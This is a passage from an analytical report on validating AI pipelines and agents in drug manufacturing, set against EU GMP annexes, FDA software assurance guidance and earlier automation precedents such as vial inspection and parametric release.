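Once the system is running, change control keeps it in its validated state. Staff follow a set procedure to assess each change to the software, its configuration, the hardware or the operating system, and repeat the relevant tests after significant changes. Reviewers then periodically look for problems that these separate assessments missed. Under the draft, they should consider the combined effect of several changes, including changes to other systems, and look for undocumented ones. For example, a new report form might shorten the incident description, and a later update might make the model rely more on that description.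 Each change could pass its own assessment, but together they could raise the miss rate.

These steps work best for functions that have one right answer each time. For example, a tester can use a script to show that the pipeline blocks the release of a batch with an open high-risk deviation. A single script cannot show that the pipeline misses at most 1.6% of high-risk deviations, because testers can only estimate that rate from a sample of reports. The 2011 annex does not explain how to choose the sample or set the limit.

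### GAMP 5 and the rule on replacing manual work

GAMP 5 is the industry's guide to CSV. ISPE, the pharmaceutical engineering society, published the current second edition in 2022. The guide has no legal force, but FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) lists it as a resource for manufacturers. GAMP 5 sorts applications by how far they are tailored to the manufacturer, from standard products used unchanged, to products the manufacturer configures, to those containing custom code. Custom code gets the closest testing because no other company has used it and found its faults.

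That reasoning is weaker for AI. A commercial language model is a standard product with many users, but their experience gives a drug maker little evidence of how well it rates packaging deviations. The 2011 Annex 11 relies on the same idea when it defines off-the-shelf software as software whose fitness "is demonstrated by a broad spectrum of users". The 2025 draft drops that phrase and defines such products by their general availability in identical copies.

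Annex 11 also contains the rule most relevant to removing a human checkpoint. The European Commission says that replacing a manual operation with a computerised system should not reduce product quality, process control or quality assurance, or increase the overall risk of the process. The draft extends the rule to software that replaces other software, and adds that patient safety and data integrity must not get worse.

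The rule compares the new process with the one it replaces, so the company in the constructed example could not remove its reviewer as long as doing so would raise misses from 8 to 20.

Whether a company satisfies the rule can depend on the order in which it automates. Suppose that before the company used any AI, its quality staff rated every deviation themselves and missed 40 of the 500. If it then switched directly to an unreviewed pipeline with 20 misses, it would halve the number and satisfy the rule. If it first ran the pipeline with a reviewer, misses would fall to 8, and removing the reviewer would then break the rule by raising them to 20. Read literally, the rule holds a company to a stricter standard if it automates more cautiously. This protects patients from losing a safeguard they already have, but it also gives companies a reason to skip the stage at which they would learn most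 about the pipeline's errors.

### FDA's Computer Software Assurance guidance

FDA issued its guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from September 2025. It covers software, including AI tools, that medical device makers use in production or in their quality systems. It does not cover drug manufacturing, and it is not binding, even on device makers. A drug company can still use it to learn how FDA thinks about software that takes over a check from a person.

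FDA recommends that manufacturers assess the risk of each software function separately. A function has "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that would foreseeably compromise safety. The amount of testing for such a function should match the harm that the device could do to a patient or user.

Manufacturers have to consider reasonably foreseeable failures, even if they are unlikely. FDA gives the example of a power outage. An AI model can therefore be classed as high-risk even if it rarely makes errors.

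FDA generally counts a function as high risk if it decides whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review", or if it adjusts a production process without additional human awareness or review. FDA does not define "limited". Approving every result is clearly more than limited review, but glancing at daily totals on a dashboard may not be.

Two of FDA's examples concern software that manages a factory's stock. In the first, the software orders materials and delivers them to production, and a qualified person checks them before use. The manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate because that person should reject any wrong material the software delivers. In the second, the software also checks the materials, with no human review before use. The manufacturer rates the risk as high because a mix-up could reach the product.

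The lower rating depends on the person noticing the mix-up. That may be a reasonable expectation when she only has to compare a label with an order. It is much less safe for AI judgements, because radiologists and education experts in the experiments on AI output caught only about 20% to 45% of the errors. FDA does not tell manufacturers to measure the person's catch rate before they rely on it. A company that classed its deviation pipeline as lower risk because somebody approves the ratings could be assuming a higher *d* than that person achieves.

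Human review is only one of the controls that can justify less testing. FDA also accepts later inspection of the product, monitoring of all critical process parameters, and data that the software collects to detect its own faults.

The guidance describes several forms of testing. The examples in the last column are invented for the deviation pipeline.

| Form of testing | What testers do | Example |
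|---|---|---|
| Robust scripted | Follow detailed steps with expected results and record each outcome | Enter 60 prepared reports and compare every rating with the expected one |
| Limited scripted | Script a few cases and add unscripted tests | Script the release function and explore the rest |
| Scenario | Work through sequences of interactions with users and other systems | Report a deviation, amend it, then try to release the batch |
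| Error guessing | Try failures that experience suggests | Describe a serious event without the word "sterile" |
| Exploratory | Set objectives and invent tests along the way | Search for wording that makes a serious event look minor |

For high-risk functions, FDA suggests scripted tests or a mix of scripted and unscripted tests. For other functions, it suggests unscripted tests, though it lets manufacturers choose whichever suits the function. Unscripted testing can uncover an unanticipated weakness, but it does not show how often that weakness will matter. The record should state the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the testing and when.

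Of FDA's longer examples, the closest to the deviation pipeline is a system for handling product that fails its requirements. One function opens a record and assigns someone to it. Light exploratory testing is enough for this function because the manufacturer separates and labels the affected product anyway, so a failure would only cause delay. Another function prompts staff to consider a recall when the product has already left the company. If the prompt fails to appear, a necessary recall may never start, so FDA's hypothetical manufacturer rates this function as high risk and tests it with a detailed script, repeating the tests in different scenarios.

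By the same reasoning, a company could test the logging and routing in its deviation pipeline lightly and focus its testing on risk rating and batch release. Once nobody reviews the ratings, a single wrong one can lead to the release of a harmful batch, so the rating function would clearly belong in the high-risk class.

### Draft Annex 22, clause by clause

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, another draft of July 2025, contains Europe's proposed rules for AI models and would supplement Annex 11. Clause 1 limits it to critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It also requires models to be static, meaning they do not learn from new data while in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. An AI agent that may take a different route on the same input would fail the second condition.

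Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. In non-critical ones, qualified staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit the intended use. If the final text keeps this wording, any language model used in GMP work would need someone responsible for checking its output.

Determinism makes a test repeatable, but a deterministic model can still be wrong. For example, a tool that gives a low rating to every report without the word "sterile" is deterministic, but its ratings would be unreliable.

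Clause 3.1, on intended use, requires the manufacturer to describe the model's "input sample space", the full range of data it may receive, including rare variations. An expert in the process takes responsibility for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing starts. Under Clause 3.2, that range is divided into subgroups, for instance by site, equipment or type of defect. Suppose a test contains 200 high-risk reports, 10 of them from a packaging site, and the model recognises all the others but none of those 10. Its overall score is 95%, but its score for the packaging site is 0%. Clause 5.2 requires enough test data for each subgroup to support a conclusion about it.

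Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", makes the principle in Annex 11 measurable. A model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. This implies that the manufacturer knows how well that process performs. In the constructed example, the pipeline and the reviewer together now catch 98.4% of high-risk deviations, so the pipeline would have to catch at least that share by itself.

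The test also needs trustworthy answers to compare the model's output with. Clause 5.3 calls for labels with a very high degree of correctness, which can be achieved by having several experts check them independently. Clause 5.6 advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels.

Under Clause 6, the manufacturer should keep the test data away from the people who build the model. If developers adjust a model until it does well on 500 reports, its score on those reports no longer shows how it will handle new ones. The manufacturer should therefore restrict access to the test data, log every access, and record when and how many times the data has been used. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model. If a company is too small to separate the roles, someone who has seen the data should train the model only alongside a colleague who has not.

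AI developers use "validation" in a second sense. The draft's glossary defines a validation dataset as data that developers use to tune a model while building it. A good result on such data is not validation in the GMP sense.

Under clause 8, the system should record which input features contributed to each decision during testing, and somebody should review whether those features make sense. At Bhandari's client, such a review might have shown, before the tool went into use, that it depended heavily on the word "sterile".

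Clause 9.2 proposes that a model with very low confidence in a result might return "undecided". Suppose the pipeline does this for 250 of the 5,000 reports, or about one each working day, and staff rate all 250 correctly. If those reports include 12 of the pipeline's 20 misses, 8 misses remain, as many as when a reviewer approved every rating. If they include only 3, 17 remain. The benefit depends on whether the model has low confidence in the results it gets wrong. A model that has learned to treat unfamiliar reports as minor may assign high confidence to those ratings.

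After approval, clause 10 requires the manufacturer to keep the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control, and to justify any decision not to retest after a change. The manufacturer must also monitor the model's performance (10.3) and whether inputs still fall within the described range (10.4). Monitoring performance requires correct answers, some of which currently come from the reviewer's corrections. Software could check the inputs without them. For example, it could detect that reports have started to arrive from a packaging site even if nobody had yet rated one correctly.

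### Less model testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

The draft does not require a person to approve every output of a critical model. Clause 3.1 covers tasks that a model assists or automates, and clause 3.3 applies only where the model gives input to a decision that a person makes. If the manufacturer has reduced its testing of such a model, the intended use must describe that person's responsibility, and the manufacturer must monitor the person's training and consistency of performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the person's work. The person may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model.

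Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, interprets the two clauses as a trade-off between testing the model and monitoring the reviewer. He considers monitoring harder because most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

Removing the reviewer also removes the justification for the reduced testing. Suppose the company originally tested the model on only 50 high-risk reports because somebody would see every rating. It would expect 2 misses at a miss rate of 4% and 0.8 at a rate of 1.6%. A test that small can hardly distinguish the two rates, although one meets the "no decrease" criterion and the other fails it. If the company removed the approval step, it could not rely on the old validation report and would have to test the model as though there had never been a reviewer.

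Removing her would also be a process change under clause 10.1, so the company would have to assess it formally even if the model and software stayed the same. A company that had followed clause 3.3 would have useful data for that assessment. If its monitoring included known errors, it could estimate *d* and use that to work out what the existing process achieves. A company that had kept only signatures would have to start measuring before it could set a target.

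Clause 2.3 separately lets a manufacturer adjust its effort to the risk, so a model with little influence on patients may need less testing, whether or not a person reviews its output. This does little to reduce the testing needed for a pipeline that releases batches.

### Where the European drafts stand

The consultation on the revised Annex 11, the new Annex 22 and a related chapter on documentation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group leads the drafting, planned to send the final texts of both annexes to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026 (*The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, 2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, gave early 2027 as the publication date for Annex 22. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical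 Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three texts as works in progress.

The exclusion of language models may be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering a different criterion. Manufacturers would look at a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and at how they could reduce the risks, instead of whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic. EMA held an expert workshop on the question in the summer of 2026.

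Such a change would allow more kinds of model in critical uses, but it would also move work from the regulator to the manufacturer. A company can check fairly quickly whether a model gives the same output twice, but it would need much more evidence to show that a model whose output varies is safe enough for a particular use.

### FDA's credibility framework for drug submissions

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a separate method for AI in drug applications. It covers models that produce information to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and does not set general rules for factory software.

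FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in June 2026. In July, RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported that the agency's drug centre had put AI on its list of planned guidance. In January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly released ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines (FDA, 2026).

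The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the draft as a seven-step process for establishing the credibility of a model's output in a specific "context of use". A company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role. The context of use serves much the same purpose as the intended use in CSV.

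In FDA's draft, a model's risk depends on its influence on the decision, meaning how much weight its output has relative to other evidence, and on the consequence of a wrong decision. The same model can therefore be low-risk in one use and high-risk in another, and a riskier use calls for stronger evidence of credibility.

Removing the reviewer from the deviation pipeline changes only one of the two factors. The model's influence rises because its rating alone now decides what happens, but the consequence stays the same, since a wrongly released batch would harm patients just as much as before. The company could lower the model's influence again without bringing the reviewer back if it based each release partly on evidence that does not come from the model, such as a laboratory test of every affected batch.

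A model's influence is easy to underestimate while a person still reviews its output. If the reviewer catches only a small share of the model's misses, the model still determines the outcome of the rest. A risk assessment that treated the reviewer's approval as strong independent evidence would set the requirements for the model too low.

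## Human checks that drug makers have already replaced with automation

Drug makers have already taken people out of some decisions, as the company in the constructed example would. Machines weigh ingredients, inspect vials for particles and pick out the entries in a batch record that a person needs to read. Some manufacturers release sterile products without testing any of them for sterility. Regulators accepted these changes on different kinds of evidence, and in every case people kept part of the work.

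### Second-person verification

US drug rules require one person to add each ingredient to a batch and a second person to verify it. A second person also checks the weighing of ingredients, the yield calculations and the cleaning of major equipment. The second person matters because a mistake at these steps may not show in the finished medicine.

FDA rules required one person to add ingredients and a second to check the work, but in 1978 the agency decided that a machine could replace the first person. Manufacturers kept asking how the two-person rules applied to other automated equipment, so FDA wrote its answer into the regulations in 2008, as 21 CFR 211.68(c). eCFR's *Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* says that a machine may replace the person performing the operation if "one person checks that the equipment properly performed the operation".

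The rest of the same regulation requires the evidence that replaces the first person. Staff must routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme and keep the records. They must also check the computer's inputs and outputs as often as its complexity and reliability require. A scale is easy to check because a technician can put a 50 kg reference weight on it and see whether it reads 50 kg.

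Several manufacturers wanted FDA to go further, and the agency responded in *Amendments to the Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (2008). One commenter argued that a validated system with real-time alarms needs no human verification. FDA disagreed, maintaining its 1995 position that computers can malfunction and cause serious production errors, and that no automated system could completely substitute for human oversight.

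Another commenter argued that validation is an independent check, more reliable than a person watching at the time. FDA replied that confirming a machine's validated status does not check how it performed. For example, a scale can pass every validation test and still drift months later.

FDA also refused to let machines check people's work. A commenter described a scanner that reads bar codes to confirm that an operator is about to add the right ingredient. The agency acknowledged that such systems might be possible but kept the human check. Its reasoning is weakest here, because a scanner probably detects a wrong label more reliably than a colleague at the end of a shift, and FDA cited no error rates for either.

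The agency was more flexible about what the remaining person has to do. Its first wording required someone to verify that the machine performed operations "accurately", and some manufacturers took this to mean repeating every calculation by hand. FDA changed the wording to rule out that reading. It also said that when a process adds ingredients continuously for long periods, nobody has to witness each addition as long as a suitable system of human oversight shows that the automation is working.

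The paragraph does not cover the rating of deviations. If it did, the pipeline would replace the person who does the work, and the reviewer would be the person who checks it. The precedent therefore supports the company's present arrangement better than the one it wants. The most useful part for the company is the idea that how often a person checks the system can depend on how complex and reliable it is.

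### Visual inspection of injectables

A fragment of glass or rubber in an injection can block a blood vessel or cause an infection, so manufacturers have to inspect every container. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) recommends that human inspectors spend about five seconds on each container against a white background and five against a black one, take a break after each half hour, and inspect for no more than four hours a day. At that pace, one person inspects fewer than 1,500 containers a day and would need about 70 working days for a batch of 100,000.

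FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) accepts automated inspection as a replacement for human inspection, and recommends that manufacturers validate the machines to "meet or surpass human inspection capabilities". This is hard to test because the same inspector may reject a container in the morning and accept it in the afternoon. In 1980, Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published a solution that treats detection as a probability and estimates it by having people inspect the same containers many times.

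La Vague's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma used the Knapp procedure at its plant in Vernouillet, France. Staff assembled a test kit in which 10% of the containers held a known particle, such as glass, steel, rubber, plastic or fibre. The rest were good, because people who expect many defects tend to reject too many containers. Five inspectors each checked every container ten times. A container's probability of detection is the share of its 50 inspections that ended in rejection.

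Containers that people rejected at least 70% of the time formed the "reject zone". Those rejected less than 30% of the time formed the acceptance zone, and the rest formed the grey zone. The machine then inspected the same containers. To pass, its average detection rate in the reject zone had to be at least as high as the inspectors'.

Here is a small example with invented figures.

| Container | Particle | Rejected by people | Rejected by machine | In the reject zone? |
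|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Glass | 96% | 100% | Yes |
| B | Steel | 88% | 100% | Yes |
| C | Fibre | 74% | 62% | Yes |
| D | Rubber | 50% | 90% | No |
| E | Plastic | 10% | 0% | No |
| F | None | 2% | 4% | No |

The inspectors' average for A, B and C is (96 + 88 + 74) / 3 = 86%. The machine's is (100 + 100 + 62) / 3 = 87.3%, so it passes, even though it finds the fibre less often than people do. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing people and machines within each category of defect, which would show whether a machine was generally bad at finding fibres. The machine's average leaves out D, which it finds, and E, which it misses.

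LEO Pharma also wanted to know why the machine had rejected each container, because its product contains harmless air bubbles and a machine that rejects a container for a bubble has not detected the particle next to it. Fifty runs produced about 4,000 image sequences for staff to check. La Vague explains how statistical tables by Knapp and Abramson reduced this work. The tables give a constant for each level of performance. Dividing that constant by the number of containers in the reject zone gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence. At 88% detection the constant is 914, so a kit with 80 such containers needs 12 runs and a kit with 30 needs 31 runs.

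A machine that rejected every container would pass with a score of 100%, so manufacturers need a separate limit on false rejects. In BioProcess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen cites estimates that conventional machines reject up to 20% of good units, sometimes more, because their software misclassifies glare as cracks and bubbles as particles. At 20%, a machine would reject about 20,000 good containers in a batch of 100,000.

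Some companies have people reinspect rejected containers to recover the good ones. *Automated Visual Inspection*, an article on false reject rates, warns that staff may then pass defective containers, and that FDA could regard this as "testing-into-compliance". Posset and colleagues would allow a second inspection only for containers the machine has set aside as unclear, for instance to let bubbles disperse.

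Deep learning, in which software learns from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules, seems to reduce the problem. Delgado says it raises detection and lowers false rejects at the same time, whereas with older tools, manufacturers had to trade one for the other. The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI-Driven Inspection* reports an 84% cut in false rejects and 60 hours saved per batch. A cut of that size would reduce 20,000 wrongly rejected containers to 3,200, but it would not by itself show that the machine still finds the particles.

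Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*, report that studies have also found better detection. They argue that manufacturers can keep their existing qualification methods if they freeze the model before testing it. Some of the authors work for companies that sell inspection technology, but their condition is sensible. Fifty runs of a test kit measure the performance of one model, and retraining produces a different one. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025), which deals with inspecting devices such as pacemakers and heart valves, also covers only models that do not retrain in production.

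People no longer look at every container, but they still check the machine's work. Posset and colleagues recommend that staff run a test kit before and after each batch and manually inspect a random sample of the containers the machine accepted. If the sample contains one critical defect, such as a crack that could let in bacteria, the batch fails. The results go to the Qualified Person who certifies the batch.

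The Knapp procedure shows how a company can meet a standard like the "no decrease" rule in Europe's draft Annex 22, and the company in the constructed example could adapt it. Five assessors could rate the same set of old deviation reports, and the pipeline would have to match them on the reports they reliably call high risk. Having each assessor rate the set ten times would work badly, because people remember reports they have already read, whereas vials look much alike. The company would do better with more assessors and fewer repeats.

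The reject zone would also leave out high-risk reports that most assessors overlook. At Sachin Bhandari's client, staff approved low ratings for serious packaging deviations. If the assessors in a Knapp test made the same mistake, the pipeline could miss every such report and still pass. Matching people is a suitable standard only for errors that people reliably catch, so the company would need a separate limit for the rest.

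### Parametric release

To test a batch for sterility, a laboratory takes a sample of finished containers, incubates the contents for two weeks and looks for microbial growth. Under parametric release, the manufacturer skips this test and releases the batch based on data from the sterilisation process, such as temperature and time. The FDA first approved parametric release in 1985 for certain large-volume injectables, the same broad class of product as the contaminated infusions of 1970 and 1971.

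Regulators could give up the test because a small sample detects little, as that outbreak showed. If 1% of the containers are contaminated, a sample of 20 passes about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Manufacturers of heat-sterilised injectables aim for no more than one contaminated container in a million, and at that rate the sample would pass 99.998% of the time.

The claim of one in a million rests on a physical model of how heat kills microbes:

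N = N0 × 10^(−F/D)

- *N0* is the number of living microbes in a container before sterilisation.
- *D* is the time at a reference temperature, usually 121 °C, that kills 90% of them.
- *F* is the killing effect of the whole cycle, expressed as minutes at that temperature.
- *N* is the average number of survivors per container.

Every *D* minutes, the number of survivors falls to a tenth. Suppose each container starts with 100 microbes, *D* is 1.5 minutes and the cycle delivers an *F* of 12 minutes. That makes 12 / 1.5 = 8 tenfold reductions, so *N* = 100 × 10^(−8) = 10^(−6). When *N* is this small, it nearly equals the probability that a container holds a survivor, so about one container in a million would not be sterile.

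Nobody can confirm that figure by testing containers, because they would have to test about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one. But a manufacturer can test the formula under conditions that leave some spores alive to count. If a strip carries a million spores with the same *D* of 1.5 minutes, the formula predicts 10,000 survivors after 3 minutes, 100 after 6 and 1 after 9. If the laboratory finds roughly those numbers, the manufacturer has a reason to trust the formula at 12 minutes.

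The result depends heavily on *D*. If the microbes are hardier than expected and *D* is 2 minutes, the cycle achieves 6 reductions instead of 8, and contamination is 100 times as common. Doubling *N0* only doubles the contamination rate. *F* matters as much as *D*, so the manufacturer also has to show that the coldest container in the load gets the full 12 minutes.

Even a correct model covers only what happens during sterilisation. Abbott's bottles became contaminated afterwards, as they cooled, so parametric release alone would not have prevented that outbreak. The manufacturer needs separate evidence that containers stay sealed.

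Regulators tightly limit parametric release. EMA's *Guideline on Parametric release*, written for veterinary medicines, quotes the European Pharmacopoeia, which allows the practice with the authority's approval after fully validated sterilisation by steam, dry heat or ionising radiation. The product must already be in its final container when it is sterilised. FDA's policy covers only injectables sterilised with moist heat. Under PIC/S's *Annex 17, Parametric Release*, the officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory decide together whether to grant or withdraw permission. The company's quality unit still reviews the records of each sterilisation cycle before release, and in Europe the Qualified Person still certifies the batch.

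Parametric release is the only one of these precedents that lets a manufacturer claim a failure rate far lower than any it could observe. With an AI pipeline, the company has to count failures. If the deviation pipeline misses 4% of high-risk reports in testing, no known law predicts how many it will miss after another month of training or on reports from a new site.

### Review by exception

A single batch record can contain thousands of entries, nearly all of them unremarkable. In review by exception, software compares every entry with its approved limits, and people look only at those it flags. US rules still require the quality unit to review and approve production records, but the software's flags determine which parts of each record a person reads.

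Suppose a record has 2,000 entries. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each needs about five and a half hours, and by the end she is probably skimming. If software flags 40 entries and she gives each one five minutes, she finishes in under three and a half hours and has examined every flagged entry properly.

However, she can no longer catch errors that the software fails to flag. If the software flags 95% of the real errors and she recognises 90% of those, she catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the total. If it flags only half, she catches 45%. If she used to catch 60% by reading everything, the software would need to flag at least two thirds of the errors for her to catch as many as before.

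The company therefore has to validate the flagging before it stops reading the unflagged records. Testers can take copies of old records and plant errors in them, such as a temperature above its limit, a missing signature, steps out of order, or a figure changed afterwards. They should also check that the limits are correct, that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and that the software flags a missing value instead of skipping it. A sensor stuck at 25 °C is harder to catch because every reading is within limits. To detect it, the software needs a rule that flags readings that never vary, or the company needs a second sensor.

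In 2008, FDA responded to a commenter who suggested that, after automated cleaning, a person should only have to confirm that the system had reported success without alarms. FDA replied that the machine's outputs would normally be key factors in that check, though not necessarily the only ones. The manufacturer should find out how reliable those outputs are and keep checking them, because the absence of an alarm is good evidence only if someone has recently shown that the alarm goes off when it should. The manufacturer might test the alarm, measure how much cleaning agent the machine used, or analyse the rinse independently.

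The drug maker GSK has extended the same approach to AI judgements. *Beyond Human Performance* (Mandal, Rachidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for counting colonies of bacteria and mould on Petri dishes, a test that helps show whether a vaccine plant is clean. One model first rejects unusable images. Then an image detector and the language model GPT-4o each count the colonies. If the counts are within 5% of each other, the system records the result with no human review. Otherwise an expert decides. The models settled 85% of samples by themselves, up from 50% with an earlier system that used only the detector.

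The 5% rule is stricter for plates with fewer colonies. With fewer than 20 colonies, a difference of one exceeds 5%, so the two counts have to be identical. With 200 colonies, they can differ by 10.

The published results do not show how often the automatically recorded counts are wrong, and a company would need that figure before it stopped reviewing them. Mandal and colleagues report that the detector has a false-negative rate of 0.6%. But they trained it on 10,000 images and retrained it on 40,000 more, then reported results on a set of over 50,000 without describing a separate test set. If the sets overlap, the detector was tested on many of the images it was trained on.

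GPT-4o's count matched the reference on only 69% of 1,152 test images, and its listed matches and mismatches add up to more than 1,152. The 85% agreement rate between the two models is hard to reconcile with the 69% match rate, unless the production plates were easier to count or the test defined a match more strictly.

The system also retrains on the experts' corrections and automatically puts the best-performing classifier into production. These updates may improve the system, but the company would have to show that each new version is still fit for use. Europe's draft Annex 22 would rule out both the retraining and the language model if regulators treat the count as a critical use.

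### Whether the precedents apply to open-ended decisions

In each of these cases, the manufacturer gave the machine a narrow question, knew in advance what kinds of input it would receive, and had something to compare its answer with. Rating deviations differs on all three points.

| Decision | Question for the machine | How the manufacturer knows the right answer | Range of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
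| Adding an ingredient | Did 50 kg of it go in? | Calibration against a reference weight | The ingredients in the recipe |
| Inspecting a vial | Is there a visible particle? | Test kits with known defects and measured human performance | One product in one type of container |
| Releasing a sterilised batch | Did every container get enough heat? | A physical model of how heat kills microbes | One validated cycle and load |
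| Screening a batch record | Is this entry within its limits? | Approved limits and planted errors | The fields of the record |
| Rating a deviation | Could this event harm a patient? | Expert judgement, on which experts may disagree | Anything that can go wrong at the plant |

Critics can fairly object that success in the first four rows shows little about the fifth. Unlike a vial inspection machine, an AI agent might have to assess what a finding means for the patient, or switch to a different set of records halfway through. Its mistakes can also do more harm, because a pipeline that misses a serious deviation may release a whole bad batch rather than a single bad vial.

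A common reply is that drug makers have never relied only on systems that give the same answer every time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch discusses language models that draw answers from a company's own documents. He notes that manufacturers already use statistics to validate variable processes such as visual inspection, and says similar principles can work for AI.

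The consultancy EY makes a related argument in *AI in GMP*. Factories have long used advanced process control, in which software adjusts production within validated limits without human intervention. EY acknowledges that this software is deterministic and AI agents are not, but argues that GMP requires traceable, controlled decisions rather than identical outputs. Even so, EY wants mandatory human review when a generative model drafts a deviation report, so its argument does not support removing the reviewer.

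Köllisch is right that randomness alone is no reason to reject AI. If the pipeline rates the same report as high risk in 45 of 50 runs, the company can measure that variation, just as LEO Pharma measured its inspectors. But repeated runs only show how the pipeline handles the reports in the test, so it could be consistent on all of them and still fail on a kind of event that the test didn't include.

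Inspection machines also encounter new kinds of defects. In draft guidance, FDA tells manufacturers to trace the source of any new particle and add an example to their library. Inspection machines and the deviation pipeline differ in degree, depending on how often something new turns up and how badly the system handles it. Suppose the pipeline misses 1.6% of high-risk reports of familiar kinds, which is the standard the company has to meet. If 10 of the 500 high-risk reports a year are of a new kind and the pipeline misses half of those, it misses 5 new reports and about 8 familiar ones. The total rises from about 8 to about 13, although only 2% of the reports are of a new kind.

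The company could make its decision more like the earlier ones by giving the pipeline less to decide. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 deviations are temperature alarms in cold stores. The company has stability data showing how long each medicine can stay at a given temperature without harm. The pipeline would then answer a narrow question against a measured standard, with a small range of inputs. It could settle those cases while people continued to review the other 4,000.

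The company would also have to validate the step that sorts the reports. Someone might write in the last line of a report headed "temperature alarm" that the door was open and there was water on the floor. If the pipeline treats the report as a routine alarm, it will assess the temperature correctly from the stability data, but nobody will investigate the water.

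## Whether an AI agent can be specified, repeated and kept unchanged

CSV depends on three conditions that a vial inspection machine easily meets. Testers need a specification to test against. The system must behave consistently, or a passed test isn't good evidence about the next run. It must also stay unchanged, or last year's results don't apply this year.

AI agents make these conditions harder to meet. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on testing and assuring agents by their main subject. Of these, 105 dealt with how agents behave, and only 14 with whether the evidence stays valid over time.

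### Writing down what an agent may do

A company can specify some of an agent's limits exactly. For example, the deviation pipeline might be allowed to read batch records and laboratory results and to put a batch on hold, but not to edit a process limit. Ordinary software can enforce those rules, so testers can check them with the usual scripts.

Instructions that call for judgement are harder to specify. Mirto and colleagues give the example of "escalate appropriately", which has no single expected output for a given input. The company could narrow the instruction, for example by requiring the agent to pass a deviation to a person whenever a laboratory result is missing, two records disagree, or the report describes a kind of event that isn't on an approved list. The agent would still have to judge whether a new event resembles one on the list.

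Vague instructions also make agents less consistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six language models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and compared the values the models passed to their tools. On a scale where 1 means identical values in every run, agreement was 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones. This score did not differ significantly between models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

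For simple work, a company can specify every step an agent takes. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, gave two small open-weight models a loan-loss calculation and a set of contract clauses to classify. Each task had four steps in a fixed order, with one permitted tool per step. With these restrictions alone, fewer runs matched exactly than with unrestricted agents in two of the four combinations of model and task, because the agents still worded their plans differently before doing the same work. Once the agents had to submit each plan in a fixed format, at least 98% of runs matched, compared with 42% to 91% for unrestricted agents. One model then took 14% to 25% less time than when unrestricted, and the other took 41% to 47% more.

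Both of Dhage's tasks always need the same four steps, but the steps in a deviation investigation depend on what the agent finds. For example, an odd laboratory result may give it a reason to open a cleaning record it would otherwise skip. For these investigations, the company could specify required steps instead of a complete path. It could require the agent to open the laboratory results and the equipment log for the right batch before rating any deviation as minor. Software can check this from the record of tool calls, and the agent can otherwise look things up in whatever order suits the case.

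### Plausible outputs from faulty trajectories

The trajectory needs checking because a wrong path can lead to an output that looks right. Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate*, a November 2026 article by Kayla Britt, gives an example from batch review. An agent compares a process value with the limit in a current, approved document for a different strength of the product. The value is within that limit, so the agent doesn't flag it, and the quality staff approve the record.

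For example, suppose the mixing temperature must stay below 40 °C for a 5 mg tablet and below 50 °C for a 10 mg tablet. A batch of the 5 mg tablet reaches 46 °C, but the agent reports that the temperature was within limits and cites an approved document. A reviewer will see nothing wrong unless she notices that the document is for the 10 mg tablet.

If the batch had reached only 38 °C, the agent would have given the right answer from the wrong document. When only 2 in 100 batches fall between the two limits, the agent will score about 98% on an output-only test of 100 typical records, even if it uses the wrong document every time. The agent would make more errors as soon as the process began to run hotter. Testing the agent's trajectory would reveal the fault on the first record.

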